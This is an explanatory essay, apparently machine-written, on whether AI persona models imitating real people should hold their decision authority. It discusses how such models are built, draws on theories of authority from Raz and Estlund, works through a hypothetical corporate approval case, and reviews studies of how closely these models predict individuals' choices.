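# Should AI models that imitate specific people hold those people's decision authority?

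## What a persona model is and what decision authority is

A persona model is an AI model conditioned on one real person's data (writings, recordings, past choices) so that it answers or decides as that person would. Researchers and companies also call it a digital twin, a clone or a double. The person it imitates, living or dead, is the person represented. An early example appears in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (Kleinberg and Anderson, 2020), which describes a program trained on many human players and then on one player's games. The further training made it significantly better at predicting that player's moves. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) later gave a general definition of a model that targets one individual rather than people in general, produces new behaviour instead of replaying old behaviour, and responds to whatever situation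 or person it meets. The paper uses "fidelity" to mean how closely the model matches its target.

Most builders of persona models now start from a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Executives have begun to commission persona models of themselves, as IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader* describes. Some people propose also letting the model approve spending, cast votes or give directions in place of a busy executive, an expert or a dead owner. These proposals claim both that the model can predict the person's choices and that it should have the right to make them. The first claim can be tested by measuring how often the model's choices match the person's. The second is about decision authority, a recognised right to make a choice that binds others, which depends on law and the rules of institutions.

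### How a persona model is built

A model may be able to imitate a famous person from the name alone. In one prompt, *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a study of simulated court hearings, cast the model as a named US Supreme Court justice, supplied the facts of a case, and asked for the next remark in keeping with the justice's style of interpretation and known politics. The prompt contained no private records, so the model could draw only on what its training text contained about the justice as a public figure. For everyone else, the builder has to supply records, usually in one of three ways.

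The simplest way to build a persona model is to put a person's records into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, did this for 500 participants in a long-running German household survey. They gave the model up to 766 of each person's answers and tested it on 183 others. With the full record, all three language models they used predicted more accurately from the raw questions and answers, laid out as a past conversation, than from a written summary of the person. Including more answers also improved accuracy, but three-quarters of the items were enough for most of the gain. They call every digital twin "lossy" because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

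A persona model's accuracy also depends on which facts about the person it is given. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) sorted the survey histories of 100 people into background, way of deciding, and values and preferences. Adding values and preferences to the other two categories improved predictions by a little over one percentage point, mostly on questions about prices. Adding the way of deciding brought no significant overall gain. A model can apparently predict a person's usual answer from their preferences, without a useful account of how they reach it. However, the information about how people decide was pieced together from questionnaires and tests, and it may have added little because it records their reasoning poorly.

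Ten years of email will not fit comfortably into a prompt. Retrieval instead stores the records in a searchable database and, when a question comes in, gives the model only the few items most similar to it. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression*, compared retrieval with a short fixed profile of each user, using the same small language model for both. The model filed news articles under the category the user would choose about 75% of the time with the profile and 76% with retrieval, a statistical tie. When it predicted how many stars out of five the user would give a product, it missed by an average of 0.46 of a star with the profile and 0.29 with retrieval. The model needs a user's actual past ratings to estimate how harshly they rate, even if a written description says they are a harsh rater.

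Retrieval depends on having a similar case to find. If a factory manager has approved a hundred pumps and never settled a lawsuit, a search for guidance on a settlement will return pump approvals.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The builder pairs situations from the person's past with what the person said or did in them, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it tends to produce the person's response. In *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026), each training example consists of an instruction to mimic the participant, a question with details such as the participant's age and the interview date, and the participant's real answer. Fine-tuning takes many examples. *Large Behavior Model* (2026), which concerns retail customers, trains a separate version only for people with at least 300 recorded examples and otherwise trains by customer segment.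 Top chess players easily exceed that number, and Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, fine-tuned 14 models on the online games of 14 of them. Hardly any executive has 300 recorded decisions about mergers. A fine-tuned model also reflects the person only up to the last training run, so a later change of mind has no effect until somebody trains the model again.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods using about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Fine-tuning worked better for everyday chat, where brevity and habitual phrasing matter, and retrieval worked better for questions about opinions and preferences. Combinations of the two did best overall. When asked about films, the fine-tuned model gave an answer that had the right tone and listed mysteries and science fiction as favored genres. The retrieval model's answer, drawn from the same messages,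 listed action and fantasy. Seven friends of the volunteer ranked the real answers first most often, while five strangers often preferred the imitations.

One volunteer and seven friends are weak evidence for a general rule. *CRMA* (2026) includes a pilot on personal notes, also very small, in which a fine-tuned model beat retrieval on questions that required inference from the notes. The rule of using fine-tuning for style and retrieval for substance may therefore not hold. The comparison between friends and strangers is more relevant to decision authority. A model that gets a person's voice right but their opinions wrong will most mislead those who know the person least, which in a large organisation means nearly everybody.

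All three methods rely on what someone wrote down or recorded, so they miss corridor conversations and usually miss the options a person considered and rejected. Where there is little evidence, the model tends to answer as people in general would, and *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a model can achieve a low average error this way.

### Imitation and assistance

Plenty of software already acts for people without imitating them. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, which its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as always-on agents. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own, and the dot brings results back for review. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) lists browsing the web, sending emails and making purchases among its tasks. Neither account presents a dot as a copy of its user. If someone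 tells a dot to order a week's groceries for under $100, it has done its job if it buys acceptable groceries within that budget, even if the user would have picked another brand of coffee.

Assistants and persona models overlap somewhat, because a good assistant takes account of its user's tastes, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. An assistant makes a mistake when it departs from its instructions or serves the user badly, while a persona model makes one when it fails to match the person, faults included. If a manager habitually underestimates repair costs, a faithful persona model will underestimate them too. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that a widely used model could spread its target's biases just as widely.

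A system can also imitate a person without having any power to act. Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, describe "Fredbot", a chatbot that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made of his dead father, which answers only with exact quotations from what his father left behind. They reserve the terms "generative clone" (of a living person) and "generative ghost" (of a dead person) for models that produce new content and may also carry out tasks. A dot's permission to act comes from an instruction that somebody gave and can produce on request, but when a system both imitates a person and acts, it is tempting to treat the likeness as the permission.

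### What decision authority is

Decision authority is different from skill. A company's best engineer may know which pump to buy but have no right to spend the company's money, while a mediocre manager can commit thousands. If the manager buys the wrong pump while acting within the limits of the job, the company still has to pay for it.

Influence also differs from decision authority. A minister may follow an adviser's every recommendation for ten years, but the decisions are still the minister's. The adviser can't sign the orders, and the public can't vote the adviser out over them.

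Access rights are the easiest to confuse with authority because the two look the same on a screen. A thief with a stolen password can send a payment without any right to do so, while a chairman keeps all the rights of the post even when locked out of an account. Careful builders separate access from authority. Mark Thomas, a consultant who made a persona model of himself, told IT Brew that such models have access, decision rights and escalation procedures, and must pass a decision to a human when it exceeds a set threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* reports a similar separation in an ordinary assistant, where the user decides what it can access and, separately, when it needs approval before acting.

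Authority has to come from somewhere, and five sources cover the cases that matter for persona models.

Ownership is the simplest source of decision authority. The owner of a field may sell it, even to a bad buyer at a bad price. Office attaches authority to a post, so a mayor loses her power on the day a successor takes over, even though her judgement is no worse than it was the day before. Appointment is a grant from someone who already has authority, as when a board gives a manager a spending limit, and whoever made the grant can usually narrow or revoke it. A licence from the state or a professional body lets its holder do what others may not, such as prescribe a drug or certify the design of a bridge. Citizenship gives people an equal vote whether or not they have read the manifestos.

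The importance of skill varies among these sources of authority. It is the whole reason for licences and a common reason for appointments, but it has no effect on how much a ballot counts. The sources also differ in whether holders can pass their authority on. An owner can generally authorise somebody else to sell the field, in which case the law calls the owner the principal and the other person the agent. (An "AI agent" is software that carries out tasks, and being called an agent does not give it this legal standing.) A doctor cannot lend a medical licence to someone else. Evidence that a persona model chooses well, or chooses as the person it imitates would, will therefore count for more in some settings than in others.

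### Speaking, advising and deciding

People can use a persona model in three ways, each with higher stakes than the last. It can speak for someone, as in Morris and Brubaker's example of a busy professional whose model answers low-priority emails in her style. It can advise as she would, by predicting her view for a human who then makes the choice. It can also decide for her, so that its output takes effect. Even speaking for her is harmless only when the content is already settled, because an email that accepts a supplier's price may commit the company.

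A persona model can go from advising to deciding without anyone choosing to let it decide. Suppose that Ines Moreau runs operations at a firm that makes bottling machines, and that the firm lets her approve purchases of up to €50,000. In March a plant supervisor asks for €38,000 to replace a compressor. A persona model built from eight years of Moreau's emails and approvals produces a note that she would probably approve the purchase after asking for a second quote. The note is advice, because Moreau then reads the file, calls the supervisor, gets the quote and approves the purchase herself.

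By June the purchasing software shows the model's prediction as an already ticked box, and Moreau handles thirty requests before lunch by pressing "confirm". She still formally decides, and the firm can still hold her responsible for the result, but it would be hard to find a request on which her own judgement made any difference.

In August Moreau goes on holiday. To stop requests piling up, someone in IT changes a setting so that any request the model recommends goes through unless she objects within 48 hours. A second plant requests a compressor, Moreau is away and doesn't object, and the order goes to the supplier. The model now exercises a spending authority of €50,000, although no one with the power to grant that authority has done so.

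One way to detect the change is to ask what happens if the human does nothing. In March the request would have waited, whereas in August the money goes out. This test wouldn't detect any change in June, when Moreau was still pressing the button. For that stage, the firm would have to look at how often she overrules the prediction and how long she spends on each file.

The August rule would be easier to defend if Moreau had set it herself, knowingly and with the firm's permission. She would then at least have been trying to delegate, which means giving another party the power to decide a matter while remaining answerable for it.

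### Approving, voting and directing

The decisions that people propose to hand over are of three kinds, and they ask different things of a persona model.

Approving means saying yes or no to someone else's proposal. The proposal limits the damage, because the approver can at worst let a bad plan through or block a good one. Approving is also probably the easiest act to imitate. Yoon and colleagues compared news categories and star ratings, which are very different from decisions about compressors, but their results suggest that a short profile works better for picking a label than for setting a figure. An approval is only a label unless it includes a figure, as in "Approve, but only up to €30,000".

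A vote is a share in a decision that no single voter makes. One director's yes vote binds nobody on its own, so a persona model's error in casting it might not change a nine-to-two result but could decide a six-to-five one. Rules determine who may vote and whether a voter may use a proxy, which is an authorisation to cast another person's vote. Voting records alone are also difficult to build a persona model from, because they show which side a person took but not why.

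Directing means telling other people what to do without waiting for a proposal, such as telling them to close a plant, hire someone, or break off talks with a bank. The model isn't choosing from a list of options, and a hundred people can start acting on a mistaken direction before anyone has a reason to check it. Past records help least with directing, because an owner's archive may hold a thousand approvals of other people's plans but only a handful of occasions on which the owner changed the company's course.

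## The argument that a faithful imitation should have the person's authority

Nobody at Ines Moreau's firm gave her persona model the power to spend €50,000. Someone defending the arrangement could answer that nobody needed to, because the model approves what Moreau would approve and the firm already trusts her. That answer relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The persona model decides as the person represented would decide.
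2. The person has authority because of how that person judges.
3. Authority of this kind may pass to another.
4. The people whom the decisions affect lose no protection when it passes.

The conclusion is that the persona model should have the person's authority. If all four premises are true, a firm that accepts Moreau's approval but rejects the model's treats two equivalent decisions differently for no good reason.

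Experiments so far give the first premise little support. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that digital twins capture how an individual thinks only minimally better than empty personas do. But models may improve, so the rest of the argument is worth examining on the assumption that the premise is true.

### Why people want the conclusion

A model with a person's authority could make decisions when that person is unavailable. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a hypothetical worker, Maya, whose model drafts her replies, negotiates her schedule and eventually attends low-priority meetings as her proxy. A plant with a broken compressor loses production each day it waits for Moreau's approval, while a model can answer at once. A model could also provide continuity when a founder falls ill or dies. Managers then have to guess what the founder would have done next, and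 a model might guess better than they do.

A third attraction is that people who now have no say could have one. *Habermolt* (2026) starts from the problem that human attention limits who can take part in group deliberation. In the system it describes, users write their own opinions, an AI agent speaks for them while they are away, and they can later inspect and correct what it said. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a personal model to help predict what patients who can no longer decide would have chosen. A relative usually has to make that prediction now, and *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that relatives and other surrogates often get it wrong and find the task very stressful.

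These are good reasons for having somebody or something decide when the person can't, but they support appointing a deputy equally well. A persona model's special claim is its likeness to the person, and likeness alone is not enough to establish the conclusion from the first premise. For medical decisions, *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that this is the right choice. In the argument for persona models, the second premise has to supply the moral claim.

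### Does authority come from judgement?

Clara Lindqvist, a company director, has an identical twin, Anna, who has never disagreed with her about a business question. Clara is in hospital on the day of a board meeting, so Anna takes her chair and votes exactly as Clara would have. Anna's vote shouldn't count, even if everyone in the room knows how alike the sisters are, because the shareholders elected Clara. They could elect Anna next year, perhaps only because she is so like Clara, but the likeness doesn't entitle her to vote before they do.

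Even if Anna signed a promise to accept every duty and penalty that Clara accepts, the shareholders still wouldn't have elected her. A defender might blame the fourth premise, since Anna now owes the company none of a director's duties. The promise would remove that difference and give the board less to fear from her, but it wouldn't replace the election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) recounts a similar case from the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer. When a chairman proposes a meeting and asks for objections, the board's silence counts as agreement, but silence commits the board to nothing if a window washer comes in and makes the same proposal.

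The case of a retired chief executive is a stronger objection to the second premise, because it involves the man himself rather than a copy that might be imperfect. He still understands the business better than his successor. A week after leaving, he telephones a factory and orders it to cancel a contract. Even if he is right about the contract, the factory manager has no duty to obey, though it would be wise to pass the warning on. A persona model of him can hardly have a better claim to his old job than he has. The second premise is partly true, since the board may well have appointed him for his judgement, but his authority ended with the appointment even though he still has that judgement.

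Suppose a voter, Tomas, has supported one party for fifty years and tells everyone that he will do so again. The election clerk could fill in his ballot before he arrives. *Habermolt* cites earlier work that defines digital representation by its result, meaning that the representative must reach the same collective outcome as the person would have reached. By that standard, the clerk represents Tomas perfectly. But if Tomas stays at home, his party should not get his vote, and if he votes for the other side, the clerk's forecast should not count.

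The forecast leaves out the act of voting. Likewise, a forecast of a jury's decision leaves out the verdict. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) observes that a proper jury verdict binds people, within limits, even when it is mistaken, and that vigilantes who punish on their own judgement act wrongly. Even if everyone who has heard the evidence knows that the jury will convict, the jailer has to wait for the verdict.

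The last case involves two persona models of one founder. Each matches her on 90 of the same 100 past yes-or-no decisions, which the builders kept out of the models' data. If the two never make the same mistake, they disagree on 20 of the 100. Someone asks both whether to sell a subsidiary, and one answers yes and the other no. If likeness gave authority, both would have it, and the staff would have a duty to sell and a duty not to. The company could adopt a rule, such as following the model that runs on its own servers, but that model's authority would then come from the rule, since it is no more like the founder than the other model is.

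If the founder could have gone either way on the sale, two copies of her may disagree about it and both be faithful, because there may be no fact about what she would have decided until she decides. This is a difficulty for a defender, who could otherwise insist that truly faithful copies never disagree.

*Cognitive Digital Twins* describes a related problem in which a man named Diego says that involving his family in his care would be harmful, but his model predicts otherwise. If authority came from fidelity to his settled habits, a good enough model could overrule him whenever he spoke out of character. Few people who want a persona model of themselves would accept that. They expect to be able to overrule the model, which is hard to explain if their authority and the model's both come from fidelity to their habits.

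A weaker version of the second premise, that good judgement is often a reason to give someone authority, is consistent with all these cases. But with that version, the argument shows at most that someone may have a reason to give a faithful model some authority, not that the model already has the person's authority.

### Can the authority pass?

Even when authority can be transferred, someone has to transfer it, and Moreau did nothing. On the philosopher A. John Simmons's account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, silence counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, it is clear how and when to consent, and objecting is neither difficult nor too harmful to the objector. A 48-hour deadline that someone in IT set while Moreau was on holiday fails at least the first condition. Like the window washer, the person in IT also had no standing to make the proposal.

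A cleverer defence is that no authority passes to the model, because it is only Moreau's instrument, like a rubber stamp, and she still makes the decisions. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) gives a way to tell when that is plausible. If the people who design or deploy a system effectively control it, they hold the power and the system is a tool. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale beyond their effective control, the system itself may hold power. A model that follows Moreau's written rule about compressors under €5,000 looks like a tool, but that description is much less plausible for a model that learned from eight years of email and approves purchases while she is away.

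Even a willing transfer of authority may need fresh justification. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, accept that an organisation can automate decisions under powers it already holds legitimately. But they argue that changing who holds a power, or what the power is, creates a new relationship that needs its own justification. In their example, COMPAS, software that estimates the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial, gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over detention that had belonged to the state. Whoever builds and adjusts Moreau's persona model could gain similar influence over the firm's spending, although the firm chose only Moreau.

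The fourth premise is doubtful for a similar reason. A model can reproduce Moreau's decision without being able to answer for it as she would.

### Raz: authority as a service

Joseph Raz's theory of authority supports the second premise. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, makes authority depend on how well the authority's directions serve the people who follow them. Kirby (2017) writes in *The Service Conception* that this is by all accounts the most influential theory of legitimate authority.

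Raz's central condition, the normal justification thesis, is that one person has authority over another if the other would probably act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the person's directions than by working from those reasons directly. The directions must also be based on those reasons, and the matter must be one in which acting well is more important than deciding for oneself, which excludes, for example, choosing one's friends. When these conditions hold, the direction replaces the recipient's own weighing of the reasons on that matter, instead of being one more reason to weigh.

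Moreau's purchasing system could meet the central condition. Thirty plant supervisors share one budget, and each sees only their own machines. Every supervisor has reason to keep the line running and reason not to take money that another plant needs more. If each judges alone, the money could run out by May, so all of them may do better by following a single approver. Raz considers the ability to secure coordination a major, perhaps the main, source of political authority's legitimacy. His theory also lets authority vary by person and subject, so a supervisor who knows more about compressors than the approver may have no duty to defer on them.

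This reasoning does not depend on Moreau herself. Where she misjudges, the supervisors would do better to follow something less like her. Under Raz's theory, a persona model would therefore get its authority from being useful to the people it directs, and an equally useful system that imitates nobody would have the same authority.

An imitation may also fail his second condition, which, as Kirby explains it, requires an authority's commands to come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects. A persona model may arrive at Moreau's usual answer some other way, as the survey models of Ye and colleagues apparently did, so a high match rate is poor evidence that it is weighing those reasons.

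In his later work Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby finds passages elsewhere in Raz that suggest otherwise, and Placani criticises the requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If this requirement holds, a fidelity score kept in the builder's files is not enough to give the model authority. The supervisors needn't understand how the model works, but according to the interpretation of Raz in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), they must be able to judge its track record.

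The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports Stephen Darwall's objection that doing better by following someone doesn't make one answerable to them. A client may earn more by obeying a financial adviser, yet the adviser has no standing to demand obedience. Raz replied that the power to impose a duty is separate from a right to rule. Nathan Adams tries to repair the theory by adding that an authority must be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with directing others. A persona model can produce sentences about responsibility, but it is doubtful that this counts as recognising it, so a cautious reader of Adams would want a human being who recognises that responsibility.

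### Estlund: being right doesn't make one boss

Estlund argues against government by those who know best. He grants that some people know better than others what the law should be, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the inference from knowing better to having that right the expert/boss fallacy, and objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He notes that even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

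In a 2006 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, Estlund argued that the inference would need the premise that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. But then Catholics would have a right to rule everyone if Catholicism were true, and deciding whether they had that right would only require deciding whether they were correct. He concludes that expertise can justify political power only if a wide range of reasonable people, including people who are mistaken, could accept the claim to expertise. A follow-up post, *On Bosses* (2006), adds that the question of what makes someone the boss has good answers in some cases, but "Because I know best" is not one of them.

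"Because I decide as she would" is an even worse answer. To be persuaded by it, people have to accept both that Moreau judges well and that the model reproduces her judgement, and a reasonable person could doubt either.

Estlund still thinks competence matters. For him, a jury has authority partly because trials tend to reach correct verdicts and reasonable people can recognise that they do, so a coin toss would not have the same authority. He also argues that authority can exist without actual consent when refusing consent would be morally wrong, as it would be to reject a decent jury system if there were no other criminal justice. It is hard to see why refusing to obey a persona model would be wrong in that way when a human deputy is available.

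Jason Brennan, quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, grants Estlund's point that competence is not enough to confer power, but argues that incompetence can be a reason to deny it. By the same reasoning, fidelity is a sensible requirement for giving a persona model authority, but it is not sufficient. A model that constantly misrepresents Moreau should not approve purchases in her name, and one that represents her perfectly still needs someone to appoint it.

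### What each view would allow

Both views allow a persona model to advise. A prediction of what Moreau would say gives her colleagues a reason to believe something, but they remain free to act otherwise.

A model that approves purchases inside a firm could satisfy both Raz and Estlund, for different reasons. Raz would want evidence that supervisors do better by following the model. Estlund writes about states, so his argument applies to a firm only by analogy, but a firm can often answer his question about bosses because employees agreed to take instructions and someone with the power to do so appointed this approver. No such justification exists for the August version of Moreau's model. Raz might still conclude that supervisors should follow it if it coordinated them well, which is the kind of result his critics object to.

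Directing is harder to justify on Raz's view, because a good track record is hard to show with so few past cases. Estlund's view would permit directing in a firm on the same terms as approvals, but it would not let a model of a popular mayor govern a city just because it resembles her.

Raz and Estlund differ more over votes. Nobody has to obey a single ballot, so Raz's test would apply to the laws that the whole electorate or its legislature produces. In principle, he could accept ballots cast by models if people did better under the resulting laws and could know it. Estlund would first ask whether all reasonable citizens could accept the procedure. Some could reasonably suspect that the companies building the models had biased them, and on his view that suspicion would count against the procedure even if it were wrong.

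### Inherited authority and granted authority

Under the four-premise argument, a model inherits a person's authority by resembling them. If that were right, the model would acquire all of the person's authority, from approving pumps to dismissing staff, as soon as it became faithful enough. No one would choose the limits of that authority or be able to withdraw it while the resemblance lasted.

A model can also be given authority after a test of how well it does a particular job. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) argues for this approach to AI surrogates in politics, comparing them to a lawyer hired by a citizen and rejecting the idea of a digital political clone. A client chooses a lawyer for skill and loyalty, and would not want one who shared all the client's mistakes about the law.

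Granting authority for resemblance and granting it for merit call for different tests. Suppose Moreau's firm takes 200 old purchase requests and has auditors judge with hindsight which it should have approved. Moreau got 30 wrong. Her persona model matches her decisions on 190 of the 200 but gets 36 wrong, because it repeats 28 of her mistakes and adds eight of its own. An ordinary purchasing assistant, given the firm's spending policy but no information about Moreau, matches her decisions on only 170 and gets 14 wrong. The persona model should have the job if authority follows resemblance, but a firm granting authority on merit would choose the assistant.

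*Work Agents* (2026) recommends a similar comparison for models of professionals. It would test the model on decisions kept out of its data, alongside a personalised assistant that knows only the person's preferences, to see whether the imitation has captured anything more. The paper also warns that limits on authority can get lost when one system hands work to another, so a recommendation should include a record of the authority behind it. At Moreau's firm, a grant of authority might cover replacement parts up to €5,000 for six months, and a named manager could cancel it.

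Even when a model's authority comes from a grant, resemblance still matters if the model's job is to do what a particular person would want. The firm should buy good compressors, whatever Moreau's habits are. But a model whose job is to report a patient's choice has failed if it recommends dialysis the patient would have refused, even if the recommendation is medically sound.

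## How closely models predict a particular person's decisions

A persona model can be asked to predict whether a patient would have refused dialysis or whether Ines Moreau would have approved a compressor. Researchers usually test such predictions by hiding some of a person's answers from the model, asking it to supply them, and comparing its answers with the real ones. They score the comparison in three main ways, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

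### Accuracy, consistency and correlation

For a yes-or-no question, accuracy is the share of the model's answers that match the person's. For an answer on a scale, researchers take the average gap between the two answers, divide it by the range of the scale and subtract the result from one:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range)

If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the gap is 1, the range is 6 and the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833.

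The formula can give a fairly high score to a guess that uses no information about the person. If equal numbers of people choose each point from 1 to 7, a program that always answers 4 scores 0.71. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the score of a simple guess for comparison.

Relative accuracy adjusts for how often people change their answers. Researchers ask each person the same questions again, often two weeks later, and measure how closely the new answers match the old ones. They then divide the model's accuracy by this test-retest consistency. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the model matches 68%, its relative accuracy is 85%.

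Correlation across persons measures how well the models' answers reflect differences between people. On a given question, it is high when people with higher answers tend to have models with higher answers. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation between people that the models' answers can account for, so at a correlation of 0.2 they account for only 4%.

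Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, use an example to show how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel a lack of control, one at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. Models given only their demographics answer 3 for both, while models given their full records answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the models with full records put the two people in the right order. In the actual data for this question, the full records raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

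A persona model of Moreau could likewise correctly predict that she is stricter than other managers and still approve purchases that she would refuse. A model that approves purchases also has to match her threshold for approval, because the threshold it applies determines whether the money is spent.

Some studies instead calculate correlation across all the questions for one person. This tends to give much higher figures, because some questions get high answers from nearly everyone and even a model of the average person would rank them correctly.

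### An illustration: 90 approvals in 100 requests

Suppose Moreau approves 90 of 100 purchase requests and refuses 10. A program that approves every request would match 90% of her decisions, but it would also approve all 10 purchases she refused, the only ones where her review changed the outcome.

A model that refuses seven of the ten requests she refused, but also eight of the 90 she approved, matches 89 of her decisions. The program that approves everything matches 90, so it ranks higher on accuracy. The model ranks higher if accuracy is calculated separately for approvals and refusals and then averaged. It matches 91% of her approvals and 70% of her refusals, an average of about 81%, while the program matches 100% and 0%, an average of 50%. If a wrong refusal costs the firm €1,000 in delay and a wrong approval wastes €20,000, the model's mistakes cost €68,000 and the program's cost €200,000.

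Relative accuracy makes the program look even better. If Moreau reviewed the same 100 files a month later and repeated 92 of her decisions, the program's relative accuracy would be 98%. If she repeated only 88, it would be 102%, so test-retest consistency is not a strict upper limit on accuracy. Correlation does reveal the program's weakness, because answers that never vary cannot track her decisions. Peng and colleagues count the correlation in such cases as zero.

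### The studies that made the case for persona models

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested persona models of 1,052 Americans. Each person spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and their views on social issues. Their model received the full transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The models gave the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's widely cited relative accuracy of 85%. Models given only a few demographic facts had a relative accuracy of 71%.

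Some later papers give 86%, which comes from a revision in which the models received survey answers as well as the interview. Kinzinger and Hartmann list 83% for the interview alone in the same version. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that 85% is not the raw rate of agreement, and that the study measured fidelity on questionnaires and set tasks, not over time or in front of people who know the person well.

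Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset that lets others run such tests. They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds, asking each person 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. They withheld 88 questions, mostly from classic experiments on biased thinking, and asked the models to predict the answers. The models' accuracy was 71.72%, close to 88% of the 81.72% accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers.

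However, random guessing scored 59.17% on the same questions, a relative accuracy of 72%. The models closed slightly more than half of the gap between random guessing and people's own consistency.

Some of the models' errors were consistently in the same direction. About 45% of the participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death and protected against a flu with a 10% risk, but only 4% of the models refused it. In a test of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to keep spending because one has already spent, the models showed the opposite of the human pattern. Such a model would badly misrepresent an executive who habitually keeps funding failing projects because of past spending.

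### The Columbia mega-study

A model can achieve high relative accuracy or beat random guessing by predicting what people generally say, so neither result shows that it has learned much about a particular person. To test whether models had learned more than that, Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, all of which they registered in advance. The studies covered topics such as privacy, political donations, news and hiring algorithms, and 1,784 people took part. The researchers then varied how much information each model had about the person it imitated.

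| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across persons |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record improved accuracy by 0.014 over a model that knew nothing about the person. Its advantage over 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. The record improved correlation more, but Peng and colleagues call the resulting correlation modest and compare it to the one between height and intelligence. They ran most of the tests with GPT-4.1 and also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models. The best correlation with any setting was 0.232.

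They describe five distortions that may explain these results. One is insufficient individuation, in which the models differ too little from one another. The models' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of a model with someone's full record differed by an average of 0.175 from those of a model that knew nothing about the person, and by 0.252 from the person's own.

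Stereotyping makes this worse. The models with full records were even closer, at 0.132, to models that had only the demographic facts. A persona model of a 60-year-old churchgoing conservative may therefore mostly reproduce the language model's stereotype of such people, whatever else is in the record.

The models showed representation bias, a difference in accuracy between groups. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Many executives are well educated and well paid, so this bias could make models of them somewhat more accurate than models of their staff.

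The models' answers also showed what Peng and colleagues call ideological bias. Compared with the people they imitated, the models expressed more trust in others, more support for regulating fees and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. Such a bias would matter if a persona model voted on whether a company should automate its recruitment.

Hyper-rationality means that the models have more knowledge and reason better than the people they imitate. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes, and they failed to reproduce some well-known inconsistencies in human choice. A firm might welcome this in an approver, but it would then be relying on the language model's judgement rather than the executive's.

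### What newer models and better records improve

Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.1, so a defender of persona models could reasonably dismiss these results as out of date. In September 2026, Wang, Hunt and colleagues tested this at the University at Buffalo in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* They first re-examined the original Twin-2K-500 predictions for 12 experiments, each comparing two groups. They checked whether the models reproduced the average difference between the groups, and whether the models predicted which individuals would answer above or below their own group's average.

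The models' answers correlated only weakly with those of the people they imitated. In an experiment on framing, where people choose differently depending on whether the same options appear as gains or losses, the models reproduced the average effect fairly closely, but their correlation with individuals' answers, after allowing for the group averages, was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028, and the highest was 0.260, in an experiment where the models got the direction of the average effect wrong.

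The researchers then compared GPT-5.4, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama 4 Scout with an earlier model from each family. Each model predicted how Democrats and Republicans rate each other and how they think the other side rates them. Party membership bears directly on these questions, so this was a favourable test for the models. In the human answers, each side exaggerated the other's hostility by 24 to 38 points, depending on the measure.

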